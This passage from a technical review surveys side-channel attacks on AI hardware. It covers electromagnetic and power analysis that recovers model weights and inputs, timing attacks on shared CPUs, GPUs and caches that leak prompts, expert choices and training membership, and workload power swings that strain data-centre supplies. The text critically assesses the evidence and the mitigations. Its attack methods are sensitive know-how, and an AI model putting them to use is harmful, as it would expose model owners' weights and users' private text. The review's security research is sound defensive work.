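All of these attacks on weights need a probe at the chip. The Kraken paper cites an earlier study, *Clairvoyance* (2022), that inferred the architecture of convolutional networks from a distance and through obstacles. Horvath and colleagues tried the same with a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090. They pointed an antenna at the GPU from 25 centimetres, then from 100 centimetres through a pane of glass, and tuned a radio receiver to the GPU's standard boost clock of 2,565 MHz.

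The trace clearly showed how many tokens the model produced, because each token requires one pass through the network. Larger batches made the passes longer. A t-test on 300,000 traces recorded from 25 centimetres away also detected changes to a single weight.

To recover actual weights, Horvath and colleagues made the task much easier by assuming that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that contribute to a sum. This left 5,106 possible values for the last one. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in all, from 100 centimetres away. They attacked three weights, and the correct value ranked first for one, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. A random ranking would put the correct value in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the leakage is probably real, but the attack fully recovered only one weight. Horvath and colleagues call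 it a proof of concept with limited practical use.

They describe these measurements as "far-field", meaning beyond the region close to an antenna where the field has a more complicated shape. The usual boundary is

distance = 2 × D² ÷ wavelength,

where D is the size of the radiating object. For the 2.5-centimetre chip and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, it is about 1 centimetre. But the circuit board may radiate too, as they acknowledge. If a 30-centimetre board were the source, the boundary would be 1.5 metres, and even the 100-centimetre measurement would fall inside it. The signal would still be detectable at that distance, but it might weaken differently farther away.

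### Inputs

The same bit flips can reveal a private input, such as a photograph or medical scan, if the attacker knows the weights. The main difference is in the number of traces. Weights stay the same for as long as a model is in use, while a user may submit a photograph only once. The attacker then has to find repetition within a single trace. In a layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights and a stride of 1, a pixel away from the edge takes part in

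9 × 32 = 288 multiplications.

This is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of traces available for a weight, but the attacker may not need exact values, because a rough outline can be enough to recognise a digit or a face.

Some accelerators make inputs easier to recover from power traces. The NVDLA design holds its weights in place for several clock cycles while the input changes every cycle, so much of the change in power between cycles should come from the pixels, with little activity in a plain background and more around edges. Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover inputs this way, but they cite two earlier demonstrations on other accelerators. Wei and colleagues (2018) recovered inputs from the power traces of a convolutional network accelerator. Moini and colleagues (2021) attacked accelerators for binary networks, whose weights have only two possible values, on FPGAs in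 remote machines.

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) describes an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Edge TPU, so commercial chips can be attacked too, at least small ones that an attacker can hold. The evidence is much weaker for large language models. In Kraken, antenna measurements distinguished a fixed input from random ones after 50,000 traces, with 32 copies of the input in every batch, but this was only a test for leakage and recovered no text.

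### Obstacles to recovering a whole model

None of these studies recovered all the weights of a large deployed model. The most obvious obstacle is the number of parameters. BarraCUDA recovered 9,564 of EfficientNet-B0's roughly 5.3 million, or about 0.2%. Once the traces were ready, calculating each 16-bit weight took six minutes, so the whole network would take about 60 years on one GPU. At that rate, Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, would take nearly 14,000 years on one GPU, or more than a year on 10,000 GPUs.

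The attacker can reuse one set of traces for many weights, but the traces take up a lot of storage. In BarraCUDA, a trace of just the first layer on the Jetson Nano contained 400,000 samples, so 20 million traces come to 8 trillion samples, or 8 terabytes at one byte per sample. Later layers would add more. Correlation analysis also requires the exact input for every trace, which an attacker would not have on a server that batches many customers' requests together.

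Bigger chips do more work in parallel. The Jetson Orin Nano has 8 active streaming multiprocessors and the RTX 4090 has 128. If an antenna picks up all of them equally and only one is processing the target weight, going from 8 to 128 multiprocessors multiplies the noise variance, and therefore the number of traces needed, by about 16. A probe placed at the chip can focus on one multiprocessor, but a large model spreads its weights over all of them. BarraCUDA (Horvath et al.) suggests using several probes at once, which would raise the cost.

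Language models also make it harder to choose the inputs. Each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker cannot set some of them to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, each sum depends on eight 16-bit weights, and guessing them all together would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations. Kraken proposes keeping seven of the eight inputs constant and treating their combined contribution as one unknown. This leaves up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses per weight, compared with about 35,000 in BarraCUDA. Horvath and colleagues consider this feasible for an attacker with enough computing power. That seems optimistic, since at BarraCUDA's speed one weight would take more than a year on one GPU, even with only 4,000 averaged traces to check. Kraken also notes that keeping the inputs constant may require interfering with the chip using a laser or similar equipment.

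But an attacker may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small extra matrices. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small set of these matrices might contain about 850,000 weights. At six minutes per weight, calculating them all would take 100 GPUs about five weeks. A well-funded attacker could afford that, but the attack would have to work as well on a large GPU as it did on a Jetson, and the company would have to keep the extra matrices separate from the public weights.

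## Testing what timing on shared hardware reveals

Timing attacks need only a clock and a resource shared with the victim, such as a processor core, a cache or a time-sliced GPU, whereas power attacks need telemetry or a probe. In many timing attacks, the attacker repeatedly runs a small task of their own and measures how long it takes, rather than timing the victim directly.

Timing on shared hardware can change because a hardware unit is slow to wake up or runs faster on certain values, because two programs compete for the same cache or link, or because the GPU makes programs take turns.

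### A matrix unit that powers down

Recent Intel Xeon server processors have a matrix unit called AMX in every core. To save energy, the processor cuts power to the unit in stages when it is idle, a technique called power gating. In *GateBleed*, Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) found that a single AMX multiplication took about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 clock cycles, depending on how long the unit had been idle. At 2 GHz, the longest delay is 10 microseconds. The saving is small, as the whole processor drew 142.1 watts with the units fully powered and 138.5 watts with them at the deepest stage of power gating.

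The five stages remained when the researchers fixed the clock frequency, so the kind of throttling behind Hertzbleed does not explain them. The stages also remained when the researchers changed the operands, the power limit or the processor's sleep settings.

An attacker whose program runs on the same core as a neural network can time one multiplication after the network has processed an input. A fast result means the network used AMX recently. This matters for networks that do different amounts of work for different inputs, such as those that stop early when they are confident of an answer. These networks tend to be more confident on examples from their training data, so an early stop is a clue that an input was in the training set. That could be valuable in a privacy or copyright dispute.

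Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. They correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. The paper gives a precision of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the flagged inputs really were training examples. With equal numbers of each kind, however, those rates give

0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.16) = 0.83.

Precision would be far lower in a realistic search. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the attack would flag 78 of those 100 along with 1,584 others, for a precision of about 5%. More accurate timing measurements would not help much, because the attack already detected the transformer's early stops without error. Its mistakes occur because the model's confidence is only loosely related to whether a text was in the training data.

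The same method can reveal which expert a mixture-of-experts model chose. The test model had two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 10 to 22.

| Difference in depth | Correct expert identified |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so timing gives no useful information at a difference of two layers. The paper presents its design as a copy of Mixtral, a well-known open model, but Mixtral's experts are single blocks within a layer and are all the same size, so the 100% result is weak evidence about models like Mixtral.

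Software that always runs every expert would hide the choice, but a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts could take up to eight times as long. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the cost of controlling the AMX unit instead:

| Mitigation | Extra power | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully awake | 12% | None |
| Hold it in the lightest sleep stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the next stage | 5% | 11.1% |
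| Hold it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset it whenever the core switches programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting the unit looks like the best choice for a server that rarely switches programs. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the variants that use the deepest sleep stages.

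### A matrix unit that is faster on zeros

AMX also finishes sooner when its operands contain zeros. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports an average over 1,000 multiplications of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with all zeros. The difference remained at a fixed clock frequency, which suggests that the unit skips some of the work.

An attacker can use timing to find out which of a network's weights are zero. They send an input with zeros in random positions, then a second input with the zero and nonzero positions swapped, and note which takes longer. An input value multiplied by a zero weight doesn't affect the time. Over many pairs, the positions that are nonzero more often in the slower input correspond to nonzero weights.

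In a one-layer network, the attack located all the zeros among 64 weights in 50 minutes. After five minutes, only 60% of its answers were correct, barely better than guessing if half the weights are zero. At 64 weights per 50 minutes, a million weights would take about a year and a half, and each weight in a larger layer would have a smaller effect on the total time. The attack does not reveal the values of the nonzero weights.

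The Lenovo update did not stop this attack, but keeping the unit awake did, because the timing difference was large enough to measure only when the unit had been asleep. Dizani and colleagues report that keeping it awake uses 2.6 to 12.3% more power. The lower figure matches the gap between 138.5 and 142.1 watts in the GateBleed measurements, so the increase on a busy server may be closer to the higher figure.

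### Contention for a cache

A cache has limited space, so one program's data pushes out another's. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with their own data, lets the victim run, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim used that part of the cache.

*SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Apple's M1 chip, whose CPU and GPU share a cache. A language model starts processing each token by reading that token's row from a large table. Each row has a fixed place in memory and therefore in the cache, so the part of the cache the GPU accesses is a clue to the token.

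The clue is not unique. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the attack distinguished 128 parts of the cache. The researchers limited their search to the 3,000 most common tokens, which leaves about

3,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 23 candidates

for each observation. They then ran their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and picked the candidate it rated most likely. The other victim, GPT-2 Medium, has 0.35 billion parameters and smaller table rows, which allowed 256 parts and about 12 candidates.

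| Secret | Attacker uses only the CPU | Attacker can also use the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the prompt | 76–81% | 91–95% |
| Tokens in the answer | 70–85% | 76–89% |

The paper's headline figures of 94.8% and 88.9% are the best results with GPU access. The keyword test was also easier than reading a whole prompt, because each prompt contained one name from a list the attacker already had, of either 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols. Even so, guessing would succeed at most 1% of the time. The accuracy for answers is harder to judge, because some of it comes from the attacker's copy of the model, and Xu and colleagues do not report how well that copy would do without the cache readings.

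The attacker also has to prepare the cache before each lookup and read it afterwards. On the CPU, preparing it took about 7 milliseconds and reading it about 5, so the attacker could not follow individual tokens from a model that produced one every few milliseconds.

### Contention between GPU partitions

NVIDIA's MIG feature is meant to prevent cache attacks by giving each partition of a GPU its own share of the cache. NVIDIA also uses this separation as a basis for confidential computing, which is supposed to protect a customer's data even from the owner of the machine. But MIG leaves some hardware shared by all the partitions, such as the cache for address translations on Ampere GPUs.

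Gu, Levine and colleagues attacked MIG in *Behind Bars* using memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that the attack can identify a model in another partition, infer the length of its text, and tell apart prompts of equal length sent to a mixture-of-experts model. The equal-length result is the most worrying because it means the timings carry information about content as well as the amount of work.

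### Contention between separate GPUs

Customers who each have a whole GPU still share some hardware. *NVBleed* (2025) exploits NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs, where one program's traffic affects the timing of another's. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues) describes an attack that does not need NVLink.

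The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads a buffer in the server's main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, a translation unit must look up where each page of data belongs, using tables that are also in main memory. These lookups appear to delay the attacker's reads. The delay grew with the number of different pages the victim wrote to, even when total traffic stayed the same. It disappeared when the researchers switched address translation off and returned when they switched it back on. The delay also depended on the two GPUs using the same memory controller. In a test with artificial traffic, a victim on the same controller lengthened reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller lengthened them by only 0.3 nanoseconds.

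Real language models had a much smaller effect. In one test, text generation added about 6 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 872, while the normal time drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds over a minute. Song and colleagues cancelled this drift in their controlled tests by timing reads back to back with the victim idle and busy, then comparing each pair. A real attacker cannot do this because they do not choose when the victim is idle.

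To infer the length of an answer, the attacker measures how long the disturbance lasts. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the true lengths, where 1 is perfect. Three conditions make this less impressive:

- The researchers set the length of each answer themselves. When a model could stop on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.
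- The figures count only runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began. In tests of the three larger models, this worked for six of nine newly started victims.
- Requests had to arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart.

Success in inferring a refusal also depends on the model. The method worked in two of three runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with balanced accuracies of 65% and 82%, where guessing gives 50%. It failed on Mistral-7B, which answered almost all the prompts it was expected to refuse.

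The victim systems leaked information because they kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it continuously. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM with LMCache, a more typical production system that moves cached data to main memory in short bursts. Under four kinds of load, the attacker could not tell whether the model was running. The attack is therefore a greater risk for someone who runs a large model on a small GPU than for a busy commercial service.

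### Time slices on a shared GPU

When two ordinary programs use one NVIDIA GPU, they normally take turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three consumer cards, but ends sooner if the program runs out of work. The length of a victim program's turns therefore depends on the work it is doing.

To measure a turn, the attacker runs an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time. This is slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU pauses the loop, runs the victim and then lets the loop finish. If the whole process takes 4.1 milliseconds and switching adds 0.2, the victim's turn lasted

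4.1 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.4 ms.

The loop barely uses the GPU's memory or arithmetic units, so it does not depend on contention for either.

Kim and colleagues recorded these times while the victim trained one of 20 well-known image classifiers, then used them to train a small neural network to identify the classifier. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.4%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used, so the timings depended on the network rather than the particular images.

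The attacker only picks a name from a list of 20 candidate networks and learns nothing about the weights, though the paper calls this "model recovery". The attacker also profiled all 20 on the same type of GPU as the victim's, and the paper does not test the attack on a network outside the list.

Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable, especially when their number changed after the attacker had collected training data. These results are from an RTX 4090:

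| Other programs during profiling | Other programs during the attack | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% |

The average across all nine combinations of one to three programs was 73.7%. All the background programs were copies of the same benchmark, so a server with a changing mix of work could be harder still.

Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length or separating customers with MIG. MIG should stop this attack because each partition schedules its own work, but *Behind Bars* shows that it does not stop every timing attack.

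### How the choice of experts discloses text

A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to experts separately, based on an internal representation of the token and the text before it. Similar tokens in similar contexts tend to go to the same experts, so a list of the experts used roughly encodes the text.

The code can hold far more information than it needs. At each layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the router picks 4 of 32 experts. There are 35,960 ways to do this, which amounts to about 15 bits. Over 24 layers, the limit is

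24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token.

Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. Because the router uses some combinations of experts much more often than others, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, put the real total information in its selections at no more than 206 bits. Many of these bits are redundant or describe the context, but the selections can still carry more than enough information to identify the token.

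Two decoders were trained to turn expert choices back into text. One used each token's choices separately and got 63.1% of tokens right. The other used all the choices in a 32-token passage together and got 91.2% right, because neighbouring words help to identify uncertain ones. It made about three mistakes per passage, few enough for a reader to understand most of the text.

This result assumes that the attacker has a complete and correct list of choices from all 24 layers. A company or volunteer that runs part of a model for someone else could record them directly. A co-tenant would have to infer 96 choices per token from timing or another side channel. Random errors in the list reduced the decoder's accuracy but did not prevent it from recovering text.

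MoEcho, an earlier attack by Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), covers more of the steps from hardware to text. According to Nuriyev and Kulp, the GPU version infers the active experts from NVIDIA's performance counters, which record events inside the chip, then reconstructs text with a simpler decoder. NVIDIA now restricts these counters to administrators by default, so an ordinary co-tenant should not be able to read them.

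Timing alone can still reveal something about the experts. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the time-slice attack beside a mixture-of-experts model on an A100 and identified which of two known candidates was the model's hidden instruction, with 94% balanced accuracy. Their measurements also raised the model's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice.

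Batching should make all of these attacks harder. Suppose 16 users' tokens pass through a layer together and each token picks 4 of 32 experts at random. The share of experts that at least one token uses is then

1 − (28 ÷ 32)¹⁶ ≈ 88%.

Knowing which experts ran would reveal little about any one user. To learn more, the attacker would need to measure how much work each expert did, and even then could not easily tell whose tokens caused that work.

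### Response times over a network

A remote user needs no program on the victim's machine, but every queue and router on the way adds noise. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the AMX delay across one Ethernet link on a busy production network, where response times varied with a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles. To recognise a 20,000-cycle delay with 99% confidence, the average of n responses has to be accurate to within half the delay:

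n = (2.33 × 30,000 ÷ 10,000)² ≈ 49.

Detecting a delay of 150 cycles, typical of an older Intel vector unit powering up, would take about 870,000 responses. These figures assume the noise is random and the attacker knows both average times in advance.

The researchers used up to 1,000 responses per bit. They combined the delay with Spectre, an attack that makes a processor briefly run code on data it should not use, and read secret memory at one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, a kilobyte would take 34 hours. The attack also requires the victim's software to contain a suitable piece of code that reacts to network requests.

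Differences in the amount of work are much easier to detect remotely. In the paper's plots for the 24-layer transformer, responses took about 56 million cycles for inputs outside the training data and 13 million for inputs from it, though the text gives the difference as only 500,000 cycles. If the plots are right, the gap is more than 20 milliseconds at 2 GHz. Most of it probably comes from the skipped layers, so keeping AMX awake would not hide it. Answer length and reused prompts also change response times by milliseconds or more, which makes them more realistic targets for a remote attacker than the state of a matrix unit.

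### Which assumptions hold in a commercial cloud

| Study | Attacker's position | Access needed | Victim | Other load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalyanapu and colleagues, local attack | Same CPU core | Ordinary user who can trigger the model | Six-layer image classifier and small transformers | No fixed level |
| Dizani and colleagues | Same server, any core | Ordinary user who can choose inputs | One layer, 64 weights | No fixed level |
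| Xu and colleagues | Same Apple computer | Ordinary program; GPU access for the best results | 0.35 and 1.1 billion parameters | Normal system activity |
| Song and colleagues | Another GPU on the same memory controller | Ordinary user who can run GPU programs | 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, partly in main memory | No other GPU jobs, but busy main memory |
| Kim and colleagues | Same GPU, taking turns | Ordinary user who can run GPU programs | 20 image classifiers in training | None, or one to three copies of a benchmark |

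The attacks need only ordinary privileges, which is realistic because cloud customers can run any program on the hardware they rent. It is less certain that an attacker would share hardware with the victim. Cloud companies usually reserve CPU cores for one customer at a time, which rules out the local AMX attack except on cheaper services that share cores. Teams within one company take turns on a GPU more often than strangers do. The attack on Apple chips mainly concerns a malicious program running on the victim's own computer.

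Separate GPUs in one server and separate MIG partitions are much closer to what clouds sell. However, Song and colleagues tested their attack across processes, containers and user accounts, but not virtual machines, which many clouds use to separate customers. An attacker would also have to get onto the same server as a chosen victim, and most of these studies start with the two already sharing a server.

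The assumptions about the victim are the least realistic. A commercial language service typically runs a much larger model, handles many requests at once and has an unpredictable load. To test whether such a service leaks, an evaluator should separate the attacker's program from the victim with the same boundary that separates real customers, replay realistic traffic, and restart the victim between profiling and testing. The result should include every restarted victim, even if the attack produces no answer for it.

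## Measuring workloads that disturb the power supply

A workload can strain a power supply even when its average power is normal. Circuits on the board, in the rack and in the building each adjust at their own speed to the power that the chips draw. If the load changes faster than a circuit can adjust, the voltage dips or rises until the circuit catches up. Repeated changes can do more harm because supplies have resonant frequencies, at which small swings build up into large ones.

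### Equal averages, different swings

Suppose GPU A draws a steady 400 watts, while GPU B switches between 200 and 600 watts every 50 milliseconds. Both use 400 joules each second, so a sensor that averages over one second reads 400 watts for both.

The effect on the building depends on whether many GPUs swing together. If 50,000 GPUs like B change level at the same moment, their total jumps between 10 and 30 megawatts. If each one changes at its own random time, most of the swings cancel out, and the total varies with a standard deviation of only

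200 W × √50,000 ≈ 45 kW.

The average is 20 megawatts in both cases. For the same reason, the power draw of unrelated jobs from many customers in a shared data centre largely averages out, as *Rented Oscillations* (2026) notes.

When a load swings but its supply stays steady, stored energy has to cover the difference. For B, that takes 200 W × 0.05 s = 10 joules, which capacitors can hold. If B stayed at each level for ten seconds, it would take 2,000 joules, and a battery would be more practical. Most data centres have backup batteries, but Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, point out that these are designed to bridge power cuts, not to smooth swings lasting seconds. Power plants are slower still, taking one to 90 minutes to respond, according to NVIDIA.

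Attacks that make language models write long answers affect the load more slowly, over seconds to minutes, according to *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026).

### Voltage drops inside a GPU

The fastest power swings mostly affect the circuit board. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*, studied how these swings affect the voltage at the chip. They ran Gemma 3 27B and a 32B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on an A100, and measured power changes of up to 150 watts with NVML. But the supply circuit's main resonance is in the tens of megahertz, about a million times NVML's sampling rate, so most of the study relies on simulation.

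One program simulated the power of each kernel, using settings for the older V100 that the researchers had adjusted to match A100 measurements. A circuit simulator then calculated the voltage. The researchers based the circuit on published models, which they scaled up from a Pentium 4 processor by a rule of thumb.

In this simulated circuit, a 10-watt swing at the resonant frequency pushed the voltage more than 105 millivolts below nominal within four cycles, while a 100-watt swing at a much lower frequency pushed it 80 millivolts below. Both figures appear to include the steady drop that any current causes on its way to the chip. The resonant trace started about 80 millivolts below nominal, so the swing itself added about 25 millivolts, or 2.5 millivolts per watt. The slow swing moved the voltage between 45 and 80 millivolts below nominal, a range of 35 millivolts, or 0.35 millivolts per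 watt. On this reading, each watt moved the voltage about seven times as far at resonance.

In the main result, matrix multiplications produced simulated voltage drops of up to 103 millivolts in the DeepSeek model and 120 millivolts in Gemma, and drops above 100 millivolts occurred twice in each inference run. A 100-millivolt drop is 10% of the 1-volt supply, and earlier research found that drops of 5 to 12% can cause calculation errors. Part of each drop is probably the steady drop from the chip's high average power rather than from swings in power.

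There is less evidence from real hardware. An industry laboratory supplied a trace in which a GPU's voltage fell by as much as 28%, but the paper names neither the GPU nor the workload. Jiang and colleagues also ran purpose-built stress programs on the A100 and found that threads quickly lost synchronization near one frequency, which they attribute to the chip's protection mechanisms. That frequency was about a third higher than the resonant frequency in their model. They report no wrong answers from a language model and leave direct voltage measurements to future work.

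Their remedy is to stagger the start of a kernel. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and many warps normally start almost together. Delaying each one by 10 clock cycles spreads out the rise in power. For a kernel with 8,836 warps at 1,410 MHz, the delays add up to at most

8,836 × 10 ÷ 1,410,000,000 ≈ 0.000063 seconds, or 63 microseconds.

The measured slowdown was smaller, about 0.7% of the run time. Simulated voltage drops shrank by around 20% in ordinary matrix multiplications and from about 100 to 60 millivolts in grouped ones. Staggering works only if the operator can replace the software's matrix routines. Chip makers usually raise the supply voltage as a safety margin instead. Dynamic power scales with the square of the voltage, so a 10% margin increases it by about 21%.

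### Swings from synchronised training

In a large training job, all the GPUs compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results before computing again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the resulting power swings with data from a production job on H100 servers. Each GPU's power falls from near its limit to near idle during the pauses, and the total can swing by tens of megawatts within one data centre. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

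Most of the swings in the production trace repeated at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second. Choukse and colleagues warn that these rates are close to the resonant frequencies of long power lines and turbine shafts. Their figures support the warning better for power lines than for shafts, because the shaft resonances they report are at higher frequencies.

They report no damage from a training job. Their closest precedent is from January 2019, when the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts and set off oscillations over a wide area, without serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues seem to describe the same event, but as an oscillating load that damaged distant generators. These differences are a reason for caution in using the event as evidence about data centres.

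Grid records confirm that data-centre oscillations occur. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion. The measurements showed load rising and falling about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for grid instability. A faster oscillation from an area with many data centres lasted about two hours. The owner of the data centre involved confirmed that the input stage of its backup power units had caused it, so data-centre oscillations do not always come from the workload.

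Sudden losses of load are a separate problem. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left Dominion's grid in July 2024, and about 3,800 megawatts in July 2026. Both times, the data centres switched to backup power after a fault on a power line.

### Bit2Watt

Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) claim in *Bit2Watt* that a cloud customer could deliberately cause harmful power swings using only the normal control customers have over their own GPU jobs. Their paper for the hardware security conference CHES focuses on local grids with a lot of solar power. Solar panels connect to these grids through inverters, electronic converters that can amplify some fast disturbances.

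| Type of test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Single GPUs of six types | Programs without special privileges changed power by over 100 watts, too fast for routine monitoring to follow |
| Laboratory | About 100 GPUs in a server room, with voltage steps of over 10% | Power changed by only 1 to 2%, so current rose when voltage fell |
| Laboratory | 8 kW test grid with six GPUs, a solar inverter, a battery and household appliances | Server power supplies absorbed most of the fast swings, but slower distortion appeared at the backup power unit |
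| Simulation | 1 MW grid with 1,000 GPUs in perfect step and 90% of supply from solar and similar sources | Current distortion of 46.8% and a damping ratio of −0.27 |
| Simulation | European transmission network | A disturbance equal to 2% of total load led to the loss of about 81% |

A negative damping ratio means that oscillations grow instead of dying out. (One passage of the paper leaves out the minus sign.) The distortion figure compares the unwanted frequencies in the current with the main 50-hertz one. Ji and colleagues interpret 46.8% as nearly half the current doing no useful work, which overstates the effect. Total current rises by a factor of

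√(1 + 0.468²) ≈ 1.10,

and heating in the wires, which depends on the square of the current, rises by about 22%. The true increase is somewhat larger because resistance grows at high frequencies. The distortion is still well above the 13% guideline that the paper cites.

The simulated load is also unrealistic. Its power formula ranges from −150 to 250 kilowatts, but GPUs cannot feed power back into the grid. The range also implies a 400-watt swing per GPU, more than the modelled card's 350-watt limit. Ji and colleagues call perfect synchronisation a worst case and acknowledge that it is still hard to achieve across all the GPUs. They attacked no production system, a limitation that The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) also stresses. *Rented Oscillations* adds that rental quotas cap any one customer's share of a site, although rentals across a region could add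 up.

Cheerla and Yogarathnam's review gives a physical reason for doubt. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the input current for one or two mains cycles, so the power of a whole facility takes roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp. The test grid also strongly filtered fast swings. However, its slower distortion deserves follow-up because voltage ripple inside the backup unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82%. That result comes from one small unit, and larger ones may behave differently.

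### Remedies for load swings

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run filler calculations when GPUs would otherwise go idle | Working software, called Firefly | Slowdown of under 5%, wasted energy, extra CPU work |
| Set a minimum power in the GPU | Artificial load on NVIDIA's GB200; simulation with the production trace | 10.5% more energy in the simulation |
| Put a filter and battery in each rack | 10 kW EasyRider prototype | About $3,500 in parts |
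| Install a battery for the whole site | Mostly simulation | Leaves circuits inside the building exposed |

The GB200's minimum power can be no higher than 90% of the GPU's rated power, and brief peaks can still reach at least 110%. Choukse and colleagues conclude that GPU smoothing alone could not keep a 100-megawatt job within a 10-megawatt range. They recommend combining it with energy storage in the racks.

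EasyRider filters fast swings better than slow ones. Its designers limited changes in power to 10% of the rack's rating per second, and the battery stage then reduces swings that repeat faster than

0.1 ÷ 2π ≈ 0.016 times per second.

A swing that repeats once a second is about 63 times faster, so only about 1.6% of it gets through. At that rate, an 8-kilowatt swing in the rack would reach the building's supply as about 130 watts. The largest dips in the production trace came every 22 seconds, and about a third of a swing that slow would get through.

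On a load from a two-GPU server, the prototype used 19% less energy than filler calculations. The evidence for most other remedies is weaker. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that researchers had usually tested them only on simulated facilities.

### Evidence from a real site

To show a risk to a particular site, an evaluator has to follow the same swing from the chip to the feeder, the cable that brings power into the site. This takes three sets of recordings with a common clock:

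| Place | What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Current and voltage on the GPU's supply lines | Whether the workload causes a swing |
| Rack | Current and voltage at the input | How much the server power supplies absorb |
| Feeder | Current and voltage waveforms on all three phases | What reaches the grid |

Cheerla and Yogarathnam also recommend recording the workload level, the state of the backup units and any protection trips. Without these records, an analyst may not be able to tell from a feeder recording whether power fell because a job paused or because the servers switched to batteries.

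The site's power buffers have to stay on and in their usual mode during measurement, because a result from one mode does not apply to another. Some backup units convert all the power continuously, which separates the servers from the grid. Others save energy by connecting the servers almost directly to the grid until the unit detects a disturbance.

The evaluator can then switch at random between an ordinary training job and a steady load of the same average power. Suppose 1,000 GPUs swing together by 300 watts each, or 300 kilowatts in total. If the swing is 200 kilowatts at the racks, and power at the feeder varies by 15 kilowatts more than under the steady load, then 5% of the chips' swing reaches the grid.

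The local limit determines whether that amount matters. Southern Company, an American utility, allows oscillations of up to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. Without smoothing, a site whose power draw swung between 35 and 7 megawatts every few seconds would probably exceed the 10-megawatt limit. Ordinary training is enough for this test. Searching a live site for its resonant frequencies could damage equipment, so that search belongs on an isolated test grid.

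Predicting effects beyond the feeder requires a model of the site and the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no model of a specific data centre that had passed a test against a measured disturbance not used to fit it. An evaluator should therefore fit the model to some of the recordings, fix its settings, and choose an acceptable error before comparing its predictions with the remaining recordings.

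## Checking from power draw whether a GPU is training a model

An inspector may need to confirm that GPUs declared for inference are not training a new model. Several proposed agreements on AI would ban training runs above a certain size or require developers to report them, and a United States executive order required such reports until January 2025. An inspector could settle the question by reading the operator's code, data and weights, but few operators would allow that. Power measurements disclose much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests logging the power of AI chips with sensors outside them and looking for signs of undeclared work. These signs include declared work running more slowly than it should, chips using more power than that work needs, and a power trace with the wrong shape for it. Most experiments so far test the shape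 of the trace.

### Why training leaves a distinct trace

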